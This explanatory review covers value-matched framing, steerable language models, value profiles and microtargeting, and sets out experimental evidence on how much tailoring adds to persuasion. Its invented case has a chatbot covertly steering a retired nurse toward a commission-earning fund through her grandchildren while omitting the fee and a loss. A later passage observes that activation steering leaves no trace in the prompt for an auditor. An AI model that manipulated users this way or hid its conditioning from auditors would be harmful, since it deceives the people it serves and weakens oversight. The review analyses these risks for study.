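# Value-matched framing and microtargeted persuasion by steerable language models

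## Steerable models, value-matched framing and microtargeting

Two arguments for a policy can use the same facts and differ only in the value that connects those facts to the policy. Before the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage throughout the United States in 2015, advocates could point out that same-sex couples pay taxes, raise children and serve in the armed forces. One advocate could then argue from fairness that people who carry the same duties as their neighbours deserve the same rights. Another could argue from loyalty that these couples are patriotic Americans who serve their country, and that the country should stand by them.

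Feinberg and Willer (2019), in *Moral reframing*, contrast the message that gay Americans "deserve equal rights" with the message that they are "proud and patriotic Americans". They argue that the patriotic message should win more support from American conservatives because conservatives tend to value patriotism more than equality. They call this technique moral reframing, in which an advocate presents a position that someone would normally oppose as consistent with that person's moral values. Value-matched framing is the broader practice of arguing for a position by appealing to values the listener already holds, whether or not those values are moral ones. A mismatched message supports the same position but appeals to values the listener holds weakly or rejects. The equal-rights message can therefore be matched for one reader and mismatched for another. A generic message is written without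 any information about the recipient. It may appeal to several values at once, or to none and simply set out evidence.

Robb Willer, a sociologist at Stanford University, told Stanford News (2015) that most people naturally argue from their own moral values, even when they address someone who does not share them. A large language model can write one version of an argument that appeals to fairness and another that appeals to loyalty, for as many readers as the sender likes. If the sender also knows something about each reader, the model can write the version that fits that reader's values.

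### Steerable pluralism

The ability to answer from a chosen set of values began as a goal of people who wanted models to serve the public better. After a model's initial training on text, developers train it further to shape its behavior, a stage called post-training. One common method collects people's ratings of the model's answers and trains the model to give the kinds of answers that raters prefer on average. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, object that this method treats disagreement between people as noise, when much of it reflects real differences in values. They propose that developers aim for pluralism, the ability of a system to represent diverse values and perspectives, and they define three forms of it.

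Steerable pluralism is the form of pluralism that matters most for persuasion. A model is steerably pluralistic with respect to a set of attributes if, given a query and any attribute from the set, its response faithfully reflects that attribute. A response does this if it "is consistent with, or follows from" the attribute, which might be a particular value, a school of political or philosophical thought, or a group of people with a shared culture. For example, a model asked whether a city should close its centre to cars should reason from liberty if the attribute is "individual liberty", but might start with the harm exhaust fumes do to children's lungs if it is "care for the vulnerable".

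An Overton-pluralistic model sets out the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer about as often as a chosen population would.

Sorensen and colleagues argue for steerable models partly by citing evidence that many language models of the time leaned toward the outlook of male, White, American, liberal and wealthy people. If nobody can steer such a model away from that outlook, it is of little use to people who do not share it. They also see uses in customization, such as help with writing in a user's own voice, mental-health tools that follow therapeutic values, and discussions in which a model presents several perspectives. They caution that developers may want to rule out some attributes, such as hateful ones, and that an attribute as broad as a nationality invites stereotypes. They briefly acknowledge that someone could align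 a model to harmful attributes, but judge the added risk from their own largely theoretical work to be minimal, which seems fair for a set of definitions. Still, the definition does not specify who supplies the attribute or for what purpose. A user can ask for an answer in keeping with her faith, but an advertiser can also supply that attribute without her knowledge.

Faithfulness is also harder to establish than it looks, because a model can change its answers a great deal under steering without coming any closer to the people it is supposed to reflect. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a test for cases where the attribute is a group and survey data exist:

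Δ = D(P₀, P_H) − D(P_a, P_H)

Here P_H is the distribution of answers from real members of the group, P₀ is the model's distribution without steering, P_a is its distribution after steering, and D measures the distance between two distributions. A positive Δ means that steering brought the model closer to the group. Suppose 70% of the group's answers support a policy, compared with 40% of the unsteered model's. If steering raises the model's figure to 60%, the distance falls from 30 percentage points to 10, and Δ is 20. If steering raises it to 100%, the model has moved three times as far, but the distance is again 30 points and Δ is zero, because the model now caricatures the group by overstating its support. Only experiments on people can show whether a caricature of someone's values also persuades that person less.

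### Value profiles, personalization and microtargeting

A system needs a record of what a person cares about, called a value profile, to answer her in her own terms. She may have stated her values herself, or the system may have inferred them from her words and behaviour. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) uses profiles written as short descriptions in plain language. A survey could supply the description. Where no survey existed, a language model read a sample of a person's past ratings, for instance of whether a comment was hateful, and wrote down the values that would explain them. A second model then used the description to predict how the same person would rate new items.

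The team measured the information in a profile by how much it reduced the second model's prediction error. On the four larger datasets, the best profiles kept more than 70% of the usable information in the ratings themselves. Demographic facts such as age and sex usually added little. Profiles carried more information than demographics in four of the five datasets that recorded both. The exception was a survey of American political opinion, where party affiliation alone predicted a lot. These results show that a short text can capture a good part of how someone judges things, which a persuader would need to know, but the team did not try to change anyone's mind.

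Personalization is a broader term that covers any change to a model's output based on information about the individual user. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) list memory stores, which keep details about a user for later use, among the ways products already tailor their responses. For example, a chatbot that remembers a user is a nurse can personalize its answers by drawing examples from nursing, without appealing to the user's values.

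Microtargeting means choosing or writing persuasive messages for narrow groups or individuals based on data about them. American parties have done it on a national scale since 2004, using databases that combine a voter's party, voting record and donations with details from commercial data brokers. In the 2016 presidential campaign, Cambridge Analytica added personality profiles to such data, though its managers' claims to have influenced voters remain unproven. Until recently, a campaign had to pay people to write each version of a message, so it might produce a few dozen, whereas a language model can write a new one for every recipient.

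The terms overlap and are easy to confuse. A campaign that sends an advertisement about pensions to voters over sixty has microtargeted by age. If it opens a letter with the recipient's name and home town, it has personalized the letter. Neither message is value-matched unless its argument appeals to something the recipient values. Value-matching doesn't require personal data. For example, a speaker at a veterans' dinner can appeal to loyalty and match the values of most of the audience. A sender who appeals to loyalty with every Republican is using party membership as a proxy for values, and will misjudge the Republicans who care more about fairness.

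If researchers tailor messages by age, sex and region and find little benefit, that result is evidence about demographic personalization but weaker evidence about tailoring to values. It is also unclear how fine the tailoring needs to be. In the value-profile study, sorting people into eight groups predicted their political opinions and their judgments of toxic language about as well as individual profiles did, but it did much less well for hate speech and moral judgments. On some topics, then, a few well-chosen versions of a message might work almost as well as writing to each person separately.

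### Moral foundations theory

Most research on value-matched framing takes its list of values from moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004. According to the theory, cultures build their moralities on a small set of concerns that are available to people everywhere, and they give those concerns different weights. The original version has five:

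- care, the prevention and relief of suffering;
- fairness, which covers equality and discrimination;
- loyalty to one's group;
- authority, or respect for tradition and rank;
- purity, also called sanctity, the protection of what is clean or sacred.

In American surveys, liberals put more weight than conservatives on care and fairness, and conservatives put more on loyalty, authority and purity. Researchers therefore usually test value-matched framing by giving conservatives a loyalty-based argument for a liberal policy, or liberals a fairness-based argument for a conservative one.

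Researchers measure these concerns with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. In one part, people rate how relevant various considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong, such as whether some people "were treated differently from others". In the other, they rate their agreement or disagreement with moral statements. Six answers count toward each foundation, for a total between 0 and 30. The scoring sheet of the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (2008) gives the averages for politically moderate Americans as 20.2 for care, 20.5 for fairness, 16.0 for loyalty, 16.5 for authority and 12.6 for purity. A typical moderate holds all five concerns to some degree, so a message can match her values more or less closely. Dividing messages into matched and mismatched is a simplification that works best at the political extremes.

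The questionnaire's scores are hard to compare between countries, and critics complained that it combined two ideas of fairness. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues accept much of this criticism and offer a revised version developed with data from 25 populations. It replaces the fairness foundation with two others, equality (people should receive equal treatment and equal shares) and proportionality (rewards should follow effort and merit). Anyone who wants to match a message to "fairness" has to know which of the two the listener means, since an argument for equal shares could put off a listener who thinks people should get what they earn.

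Moral foundations theory is disputed. *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Schein and Gray, 2017) rejects the idea of separate foundations, and *Morality in Our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics* (Gray and Pratt, 2024) traces moral judgments across cultures to perceptions of harm. Value-matched framing could work even if the theory is wrong, because it requires only that people differ in which appeals persuade them.

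### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a proposal from 0 to 100, read a randomly assigned message, and then rate their agreement again. A control group reads something unrelated, or nothing, so that researchers can measure changes unrelated to the message, since people don't always answer the same question the same way twice. The effect of a message is the average change among those who read it minus the average change in the control group. Some studies skip the first rating and compare only the final ones, which is valid because random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, apart from chance.

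Here is an invented experiment with four groups, each of which begins at an average of 40 points.

| Group | Average afterwards | Effect of the message |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 41 | – |
| Mismatched message | 42 | 1 point |
| Best generic message | 47 | 6 points |
| Value-matched message | 49 | 8 points |

The value-matched message moved people by 8 points and beat the mismatched message by 7, but neither figure measures the benefit of knowing the reader's values. That benefit is 2 points here, the effect of the tailored message minus the effect of the best generic message a sender could have given to everybody. Comparing the tailored message with a weaker generic one would make the benefit look larger than it is. So would comparing it only with the mismatched message, especially if that message annoys readers and pushes them the other way, as Feinberg and Willer warn it can.

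Because not every study uses a 100-point scale, researchers often compare results by dividing each effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. If the standard deviation in the invented experiment is 25 points, the matched message has an effect of 0.32 standard deviations and the gain from tailoring is 0.08. A shift of 0.4 points on a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.25 is also 0.32 standard deviations. However, the same shift in points converts to a larger number of standard deviations when opinions in the sample vary less.

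Detecting small gains requires large samples. With the usual 5% significance threshold and 80% chance of detecting a real effect, an experiment that compares only final answers needs roughly 150 people per group to detect an effect of 8 points, and about 2,450 per group to detect a gain of 2 points. Asking the question beforehand as well reduces these numbers, by nearly two thirds if first and final answers correlate at 0.8. Even so, a study with a few hundred participants can show that a matched message persuades without showing whether the matching helped. If such a study finds no gain from tailoring, the true gain may be zero or a couple of points.

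Researchers take most of these measurements within minutes of participants reading a message. To learn whether an effect lasts, they have to survey the same people again weeks later, and to learn whether it changes behavior, they have to record donations, signatures or votes. Some studies only ask participants how convincing a message seemed, which is weaker evidence because people can rate an argument highly without changing their opinion.

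## How steering to a person's values could serve manipulation

A retired nurse asks a chatbot whether she should move her savings from a deposit account into an investment fund. She has talked to the chatbot for months, and its memory holds many remarks about her grandchildren. The company that runs it earns a commission on every sale of the fund. The chatbot answers that the fund has grown faster than deposit accounts over the past twenty years, and that the difference could help put her grandchildren through university. Both statements are true, but the chatbot leaves out the commission and the year the fund lost a third of its value.

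This invented case needs nothing beyond the value profiles and steerable models that developers built for benign reasons. It takes four steps:

1. The system obtains a value profile of the user, in this case from things she said for other reasons.
2. The operator conditions the model on the profile, which means that the model's answers now depend on what the profile contains.
3. Someone other than the user gives the system an aim. The company might write it into the model's instructions. It might also train the model on records of which answers led to sales, and then nobody has to state the aim at all.
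4. The model picks the reasons for buying the fund that fit her profile and words its answer around them.

An honest adviser who knew the nurse well would also talk about her family, but the chatbot has a different aim. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) describes personalization with a formula that helps to show this difference. An ordinary language model chooses each word with a probability that depends on the words before it, p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁). In a personalized model, the probability also depends on the user, p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁, U). A persuader would add its aim, g, to get p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁, U, g). The nurse can read the words without being able to see g, and she may not know what is in U.

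A persuader needs more than steerable pluralism. A model that faithfully reflected the nurse's values might generate advice to leave the money where it is, because the grandchildren may need it soon. The persuader has to fix the conclusion and vary only the reasons. The argument therefore depends on how well an operator can control the values a model appeals to, and on how much matching those values to the person adds to a sales pitch that would work on anybody.

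### Prompts, reward models and activation steering

The easiest way to condition a model on a person's profile is to put the profile in its prompt, the text it reads before it answers. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) measured how far prompts move six small open models. The researchers gave each model one or more statements to treat as its principles, all expressing the same trait, such as agreeableness or a political leaning. Then they asked it, yes or no, whether it would say other statements of that kind. On their index, 1 is the distance between a model that always answers in line with the trait and one that always answers against it. A single statement moved Llama 3 8B by an average of 0.22 toward a trait and 0.56 away from it, and Granite 7B by 0.05 and 0.16. The shifts toward a trait were smaller partly because a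 model that already gives agreeable answers nearly every time has little room to become more agreeable. Larger models moved further, which suggests that these figures understate how far prompts can move current models.

Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, ran a broader test on ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They told each model to answer 500 questions as a person who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects one of 32 values. A judging model then ranked each answer among texts whose support for the value the team had already estimated, which gave the answer a score from −10 to 10. The team used rankings because different models' direct ratings often conflicted on whether a text supported or opposed a value. Such reversals occurred for 48% of items with direct ratings and 29% with rankings, so the rankings are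 still noisy.

Some models were much easier to steer than others. Grok-4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 moved far in both directions, while Claude 4 Sonnet and Phi-4 moved little, especially when prompted to reject benevolence or concern for all people. Conformity hardly moved in any model. Models refused most often when prompted to reject a value strongly, and relatively rarely when prompted to embrace one. A persuader who wants to appeal to someone's loyalty or compassion needs the model to embrace that value, so training a model to refuse to play a callous person would seldom hinder such a persuader.

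Some other weaknesses would also matter less to a persuader than to a developer who wants to represent people faithfully. When Kim and colleagues set five values at once, the value with the strongest positive setting dominated the answer, and the values that the model should have rejected were mostly just weakened. A profile of the nurse might record strong concern for her family and a mild dislike of risk. A model that let the strong value outweigh the mild one too heavily would represent her badly but sell the fund better. Steering also worked about as well on questions that had little to do with the chosen value, because the models came up with reasons to connect the two. When the team prompted models once and then asked 100 questions in a row, the effect of the prompt faded, but an operator could repeat the profile at every turn.

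The same team built value profiles for 22 demographic groups from a small part of an American opinion survey. With these profiles, Phi-4 predicted a group's most common answer 55.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% when the prompt only named the group. Two other models improved by between two and three percentage points. The steered models were still wrong more than 40% of the time. The team measured the values that models express and did not test whether the answers persuade anyone. They warn that others could misuse steering, and they forbid the use of their data and methods for political manipulation.

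A more elaborate approach gives each user a reward model, a second model that scores possible answers, usually by predicting which ones people would prefer. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) builds the score for user u from a few reward functions that all users share:

r_u(q, y) = c₁r₁(q, y) + c₂r₂(q, y) + … + c_K r_K(q, y)

Here q is the question, y is a possible answer, and the weights c₁ to c_K belong to the user. One function might reward brevity and another warmth. The system needs a lot of data to learn the functions, but it can then estimate a new user's weights from her responses to a few well-chosen comparisons. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) instead infers a hidden variable for each user and conditions both the reward model and the answering model on it. *Personalized Alignment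 Revisited* (2026) lists several more methods that combine shared factors with individual weights. An operator can use such scores without retraining the answering model. As *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) explains, the model can write several candidate answers, and the user's reward model can then select the one that suits her best.

These reward models predict which answers a person will like, but an answer may please her without changing her opinion. To use the method for persuasion, an operator would need to train the reward model on records of what changed people's minds or what they bought. Tailoring to the individual may also contribute little. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier. The team had used those ratings to train one model that learned a separate numerical code for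 each person and another that learned from everyone's pooled ratings. In blind conversations, participants preferred both trained models to an ordinary model and to one with their details in its prompt. The individual version did only slightly better than the pooled one, so most of the benefit came from learning what people in general like. That included flattery, as both trained models became more sycophantic. They also did more to build a relationship with the user.

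Activation steering changes a model's internal state while it writes. Each layer of the model represents every word or piece of a word as a list of numbers, h. Researchers find a direction v that stands for a value by comparing these numbers across pairs of texts that describe the same situation, where one text expresses the value and the other opposes it. They then replace h with h + λv, where λ sets the strength of the steering. *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a pool of 31 values. It steers a small model to write a comment from the perspective of the requested value, and a second model uses the comment to guide the final answer. On a set of general benchmarks, the answers reflected the requested value or group 37.3% of the time, about the same as the 37.7% that a rival method achieved by prompting models to play different personas. On health questions,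 *VISPA* was the best or nearly the best method with most of the models tested. Kim and colleagues got only limited control from a similar technique on Qwen3-32B.

Activation steering requires access to a model's internals, which the customers of most commercial models don't have. Prompting alone already gives coarse control over the values in a model's answers, with almost no effort. A persuader who can write a prompt would therefore gain little from steering, except that an auditor who read the prompt would find no trace of the target's value profile.

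### How much a perfect match can add

Let t(m, x) be the effect of message m on person x, in points on an opinion scale. The largest possible gain from tailoring is

G = E[maxₘ t(m, x)] − maxₘ E[t(m, x)]

where E is the average over all the people the sender wants to reach. Before the minus sign, each person gets the message that moves them most. After it, the sender picks the single message with the best average and gives it to everyone. Decision theorists call the same quantity the expected value of perfect information. It can't fall below zero, because a sender who knows everything about everyone is still free to send them all the same message.

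Take two groups of equal size and two frames, or ways of presenting the argument.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets frame A | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Everyone gets frame B | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Each group gets its matched frame | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Each group gets its mismatched frame | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

The best single frame, A, yields 4.5 points. Perfect matching yields 5.5, so tailoring gains 1.0 point. Matched and mismatched messages differ by 3.0 points, three times that gain.

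Real profiles contain mistakes. If the profile puts each person in the right group with probability p, matching yields 5.5p + 2.5(1 − p), or 2.5 + 3p. This exceeds the 4.5 points from sending frame A to everyone only when p is greater than 2/3. At 80% accuracy, matching yields 4.9 points, a gain of 0.4 out of a possible 1.0. If the sender assigns groups by coin toss, matching yields 4.0, half a point less than sending frame A to everyone. A careful sender can avoid that loss by using frame A as the default and switching to B only for people who belong to group 2 with a probability above 2/3.

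Matching messages to people's values may gain the sender nothing, even when those values are quite different. If frame A moved group 2 by 5 points and frame B moved it by 4, A would be the better choice for both groups, even though B appeals to what group 2 cares about. A strong generic message also narrows the gain. If the original example included a plain message that moved both groups by 5 points, the best single message would yield 5.0 and perfect matching would still yield 5.5, cutting the gain in half. Being able to produce many versions easily helps the sender improve the best single message as well as the matched ones, since one version out of a thousand may work well on nearly everyone.

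Nobody can observe t(m, x) for two messages on the same person, because reading the first can affect how that person responds to the second. Senders have to estimate average effects across similar people, and will normally fall short of G. But even a gain of zero would not settle whether the company treated the nurse fairly.

### When value-matched framing is manipulation

There is a good case for matching a message to a person's values. People can support the same thing for different reasons, and a speaker who gives only her own may leave out the ones her listener would accept. A religious farmer may have no patience for talk of climate justice and still believe that he holds his land in trust for later generations. If a subsidy scheme really protects the soil, an advocate who tells him so gives him a relevant fact in terms he can judge for himself, and he is free to dispute it. A generic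 message would be no more respectful, and would leave him to work out the connection alone.

One objection is that the advocate may be insincere. She may not care about stewardship at all, and a chatbot can argue from stewardship with the farmer and from equality with his daughter a minute later. The philosopher John Rawls thought that citizens may argue from premises they don't share as long as they openly say so, which seems a fair condition. A sound argument stays sound no matter who makes it, so insincerity is mainly a problem for listeners who trust the speaker because they think she is one of them.

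Hidden aims and selective reasons are more serious. The nurse would have discounted the chatbot's advice if she had known about the commission, as people discount a car dealer's claims. An answer that gives only selected reasons can also mislead her even if every sentence in it is true. A generic sales pitch could have both faults, but a profile makes the selection more effective because it indicates which reason will matter most to her and so best distract her from what the answer leaves out.

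A profile may also fail to separate values from weaknesses. The nurse's remarks about her grandchildren may express love, or guilt that she sees so little of them. A system that learns only which remarks predict a sale isn't trained to distinguish the two, so it may exploit the guilt. This objection counts more directly against tailoring itself than the others do, because a sender who knew nothing about her could exploit her guilt only by luck.

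Whether the nurse's case counts as manipulation depends on which published definition is used. *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) quotes one that requires "intentionally and covertly influencing" a person's decisions by exploiting vulnerabilities in how she makes them. The company hid its commission, but the definition applies only if a grandmother's love is a vulnerability, which is unclear. Another problem, which Klenk (2024) raises in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, is that definitions based on hidden influence must specify what has to stay hidden. It could be the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism or the way someone produced the message. The nurse can see that the chatbot wants her to buy the fund, but not that it brought up her grandchildren because of her profile.

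*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and human autonomy, a definition that doesn't depend on vulnerabilities. It contrasts this with rational persuasion, which has transparent goals and succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny. The chatbot's answer fails both conditions, since its goal is hidden and its case might not convince the nurse once she heard about the bad year. If the chatbot had disclosed the commission and the loss, and then made the same point about university fees, its answer would have counted as rational persuasion.

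One definition of manipulation for AI systems considers incentives, intent and covertness. Intent is awkward to apply to software. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) adopts a test under which a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective. Suppose the chatbot works remembered details into every answer. Its mention of the grandchildren would then not be part of a plan to sell the fund. If the company had trained it on sales records, the same mention could be part of such a plan. An investigator couldn't tell which is true from one conversation and would have to compare many answers, with and without the commission. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) treats covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. By that standard, many recommendation systems may already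 be covert, because few people understand how they work.

Definitions of manipulation that rely on covertness have trouble with open pressure. If the chatbot discloses everything and adds that a loving grandmother would not hesitate, it hides nothing, yet the remark works by making her ashamed to think it over. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) can cover this case because it counts as manipulation both influence that escapes a person's awareness and influence that stirs up feelings she is aware of against her own considered judgment. It also concedes that the distinction is hard to apply in practice, since a good fitness coach mixes medical evidence with emotional appeals. Klenk favors a different test, which he calls the indifference criterion. Roughly, an influence is manipulative if whoever exerts it wants it to work and does not care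 whether it shows the person real reasons. That fits a system that tries out frames and keeps whichever one sells, even if the winning frame happens to contain a good reason.

Most of these definitions center on influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment. In this sense, the chatbot manipulated the nurse when it concealed the commission and the loss, and it used the appeal to her grandchildren to distract her from those facts. If she had known both facts, the same appeal would have been ordinary persuasion, as long as it did not play on her guilt.

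### The bounds of personalization

In their 2024 article, Kirk and colleagues count adaptation to a user's values among the benefits of personalization. For instance, a model adapted to a user's culture need not assume a Western ceremony when she asks what a wedding looks like. The risks they list include profiling without consent, fraud that draws on intimate knowledge of the user, and highly persuasive micro-targeted advertising, which they consider particularly damaging when people are unaware of the influence. They add that a system that infers a user's traits from her behavior is more likely to invade her privacy, while one that relies on her explicit ratings is more likely to reinforce her biases. Participants in *PRISM-X* looked more favorably on methods that ask people for their preferences than on methods that infer them from demographics, chat history or psychological profiles.

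The 2024 article proposes three tiers of limits on personalization, and nothing in a lower tier may break the rules of a higher one. The top tier is the law, which forbids some outputs for every user, such as child abuse material or incitement to genocide. In the second tier, each company or developer community sets limits on behavior that is legal but risky or contested. For example, one developer might let users turn a model toward the far left or far right, while another might allow only centrist positions. In the third tier, users can freely adjust whatever remains, such as reading level, style and what the model remembers.

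The examples in all three tiers concern what a user may make a model say. They fit someone who wants a racist chatbot better than they fit the nurse, who asked for nothing improper and received an answer that almost any content rule would allow. A company could use the middle tier to limit the aims its models serve as well as what they say. But Kirk and colleagues expect companies to base these limits partly on business ethics and partly on profit motives, and in the nurse's case the company that would set the limit also earns the commission.

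## Experiments with matched messages written by people

The value of the nurse's profile to the company depends on how much better a matched argument sells than a good argument sent to every customer. Psychologists had run hundreds of experiments on matching before language models could write the messages. Most compared matched messages with mismatched ones, which can exaggerate the advantage of matching.

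### Moral reframing on political issues

*From Gulf to Bridge* (Feinberg and Willer, 2015) tested moral reframing by giving conservatives arguments for same-sex marriage and national health insurance, and liberals arguments for high military spending and for making English the official language of the United States. Some readers got a version matched to their values, such as the patriotic case for same-sex marriage for conservatives, and others got a mismatched one. According to Stanford News, the matched version was significantly more persuasive on all four issues. The choice of values therefore mattered, but a sender who gave the patriotic argument to everyone, liberals included, might have done just as well as one who matched arguments to readers.

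*Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* (Völkel and Feinberg, 2016) applied the technique to the 2016 presidential candidates. An argument that Donald Trump had been disloyal reduced conservatives' support for him more than an argument that he was unfair. The two arguments did not differ significantly in their effect on liberals, perhaps because few liberals supported him to begin with. Against Hillary Clinton, the fairness argument reduced liberals' support more than the loyalty argument did, while conservatives responded about equally to both.

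In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) review these experiments and assess the 2015 results less favorably than the news report did. They accept that reframing had an effect but call the findings on the four issues mixed, and they argue that the design could not show whether fairness arguments also persuade conservatives. They also describe a later study in which progressive candidates used the language of loyalty, authority and purity. The candidates gained support among conservatives without losing any among liberals, so a campaign with such a message does not need to identify which voters are conservative and which are liberal.

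### Arguments that work on both sides

Jansson and Strimling ran their own experiment to test which arguments change whose opinions. American participants rated nine moral positions on a scale from −100 to 100, including support for universal healthcare and opposition to pornography. A week later, they rated the positions again. Just before this second rating, one group read short arguments based on care and fairness, another read arguments based on loyalty, authority and purity, and a control group read none. For example, the care and fairness argument for military spending was that the armed forces defend human rights and people who cannot defend themselves, while the other group read that military strength deters enemies and unites the nation. The analysis covered 375 people. The table gives the average change in each group minus the change in the control group.

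| | Care and fairness arguments | Loyalty, authority and purity arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 9.2 points | 8.0 points |
| Liberals | 8.9 points | −2.2 points |

The −2.2 shift is too close to zero to count as a real effect. The other three shifts are each about half a standard deviation, but averaging over nine issues removes much of the variation between people. On a typical single issue, a 9-point shift would be only about 0.19 standard deviations.

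Among liberals, the matched arguments beat the mismatched ones by 11 points. But tailoring by ideology added nothing, because arguments from care and fairness worked best for both groups. This fits the self-reports of the conservatives in this sample, who scored slightly higher on care and fairness (3.2 out of 5) than on the other three foundations (2.9).

Matching arguments to a person's moral values might work better than matching them to party labels. Among people who read the loyalty, authority and purity arguments, each extra point of support for those foundations went with about 7 more points of opinion change, and each extra point for care and fairness went with nearly 8 fewer. According to the fitted equations, a conservative who scores 3.5 on the first set of values and 2.5 on the second would move 14 points toward the position after reading the loyalty, authority and purity arguments,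 and would not move toward it at all after reading the other arguments. Once the equation included these scores, ideology predicted nothing further. This evidence is weak because each equation rests on about 120 people, who filled in the moral questionnaire after reading the arguments.

### The average over 702 experiments

Moral reframing is a branch of motivational matching, in which researchers fit a message to people's goals, needs or values. An advertisement for volunteering might stress career contacts to one person and the good of society to another. *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled 702 such experiments with 206,482 participants, from publications up to the end of 2018. Matched messages outperformed comparison messages by an average of r = 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.22), or about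 0.4 standard deviations. Earlier reviews of other kinds of tailoring, such as by age or by beliefs about health risks, mostly found averages below r = 0.10.

The size of the advantage depends on the comparison:

| Matched message compared with | r | Standard deviations (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| A message that conflicts with the person's motives | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| A message that neither fits nor conflicts | 0.19 | 0.39 |
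| A generic message | 0.17 | 0.35 |

A matched message's advantage is thus about four ninths smaller over a generic message than over a conflicting one. The remaining 0.35 standard deviations would still be a large gain from tailoring, but there are good reasons to expect less in practice. Nobody had picked the generic messages as the best of many candidates, as a serious campaign would. Nearly two thirds of the experiments used students. The average is also higher because many researchers created the motive they then matched, for example by having people think about safety before reading a message about safety. Those experiments averaged 0.22, compared with 0.17 where researchers measured a motive and 0.14 where they inferred it from something else, such as nationality. The last two figures do not differ significantly. All these comparisons are between different experiments, which may also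 have differed in other ways.

Individual results vary widely. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues expect about half of all effects to be 0.20 or higher and about a tenth to be −0.20 or lower. The effects roughly follow a bell curve, so the matched message should do worse than the comparison message about a quarter of the time. The average effect was larger for consumer choices than for health, and larger soon after the message than later.

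Journals tend to publish successes, which could inflate any such average. The team ran 152 statistical tests for this and other biases. Of these, 32 were significant, with 18 pointing to inflated effects and 14 to the reverse. Dissertations, which students write up whatever the outcome, showed no clear overall difference from journal articles. However, claims about matching rest on results that test whether a message's effect depends on the reader, and a suspicious number of those results had only just reached statistical significance. Publication bias may well have raised the average effect, but it probably did not create it.

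### The cost of a mismatch

A matched message may beat a mismatched one because the match helps, because the mismatch hurts, or both. *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?* (Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder, 2025) separated these effects by adding a neutral message. Each of 1,101 Americans saw one of three advertisements for a fictional charity that worked to reduce crime and improve relations with the police. The liberal version promised services such as education for people with criminal records, the conservative version promised neighborhood watch groups, and the neutral version promised programs designed with community leaders.

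Moderate liberals liked the charity 1.05 standard deviations less after the conservative advertisement than after the neutral one. The liberal advertisement raised their opinion by only 0.07. The matched advertisement clearly beat the neutral one only among people near the ends of the political scale, but the mismatched advertisement did worse than the neutral one across nearly the whole scale. The mismatched advertisement also made people more inclined to act against the charity, for example by discouraging a friend from volunteering. Without the neutral advertisement for comparison, the results would have looked like strong evidence that matching works.

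The researchers' fitted lines give a rough estimate of the gain from tailoring. For people spread evenly over the political scale, as this sample was, matched advertisements outperform mismatched ones by about two thirds of a standard deviation. Giving each person whichever of the three advertisements suits them best does better than giving everyone the neutral one by only about 0.06 standard deviations. A cruder method, giving the liberal version to everyone left of center and the conservative version to everyone right of center, does slightly worse than giving everyone the neutral one.

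These advertisements named their politics openly, which probably made mismatches more irritating than they would be in moral reframing. A conservative usually cares about fairness too, so an argument from fairness may fit her values weakly without offending her. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues point to earlier experiments on moral framing in which the supposedly mismatched messages did about as well as neutral ones and sometimes better. If mismatched arguments do less harm, the difference between matched and mismatched arguments should shrink, but that alone does not increase the gain from matching over a good neutral argument.

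### Choosing advertisements by prediction

A political campaign can tailor its advertising without a theory of values by trying out advertisements on a sample of voters and seeing who responds to which. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*. They used data from an initial trial to train a statistical model to predict, from a person's characteristics, which advertisement would persuade that person most. In a new experiment, they compared the model's choices with two simpler strategies, one of which was to show everyone the advertisement that had done best overall.

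This study comes close to measuring the gain from tailoring directly. When all the advertisements promoted the same policy, the targeted ones were on average at least 70% more persuasive than the alternatives. That figure is relative, so it sounds larger than the change in opinion behind it. If the best single advertisement moved people by 3 points on a 100-point scale, a 70% improvement would add about 2 points. Most of the advantage came from one of the two policies in the study. The advantage was smaller in a second experiment, where the team used targeting to choose which policy to present to each person.

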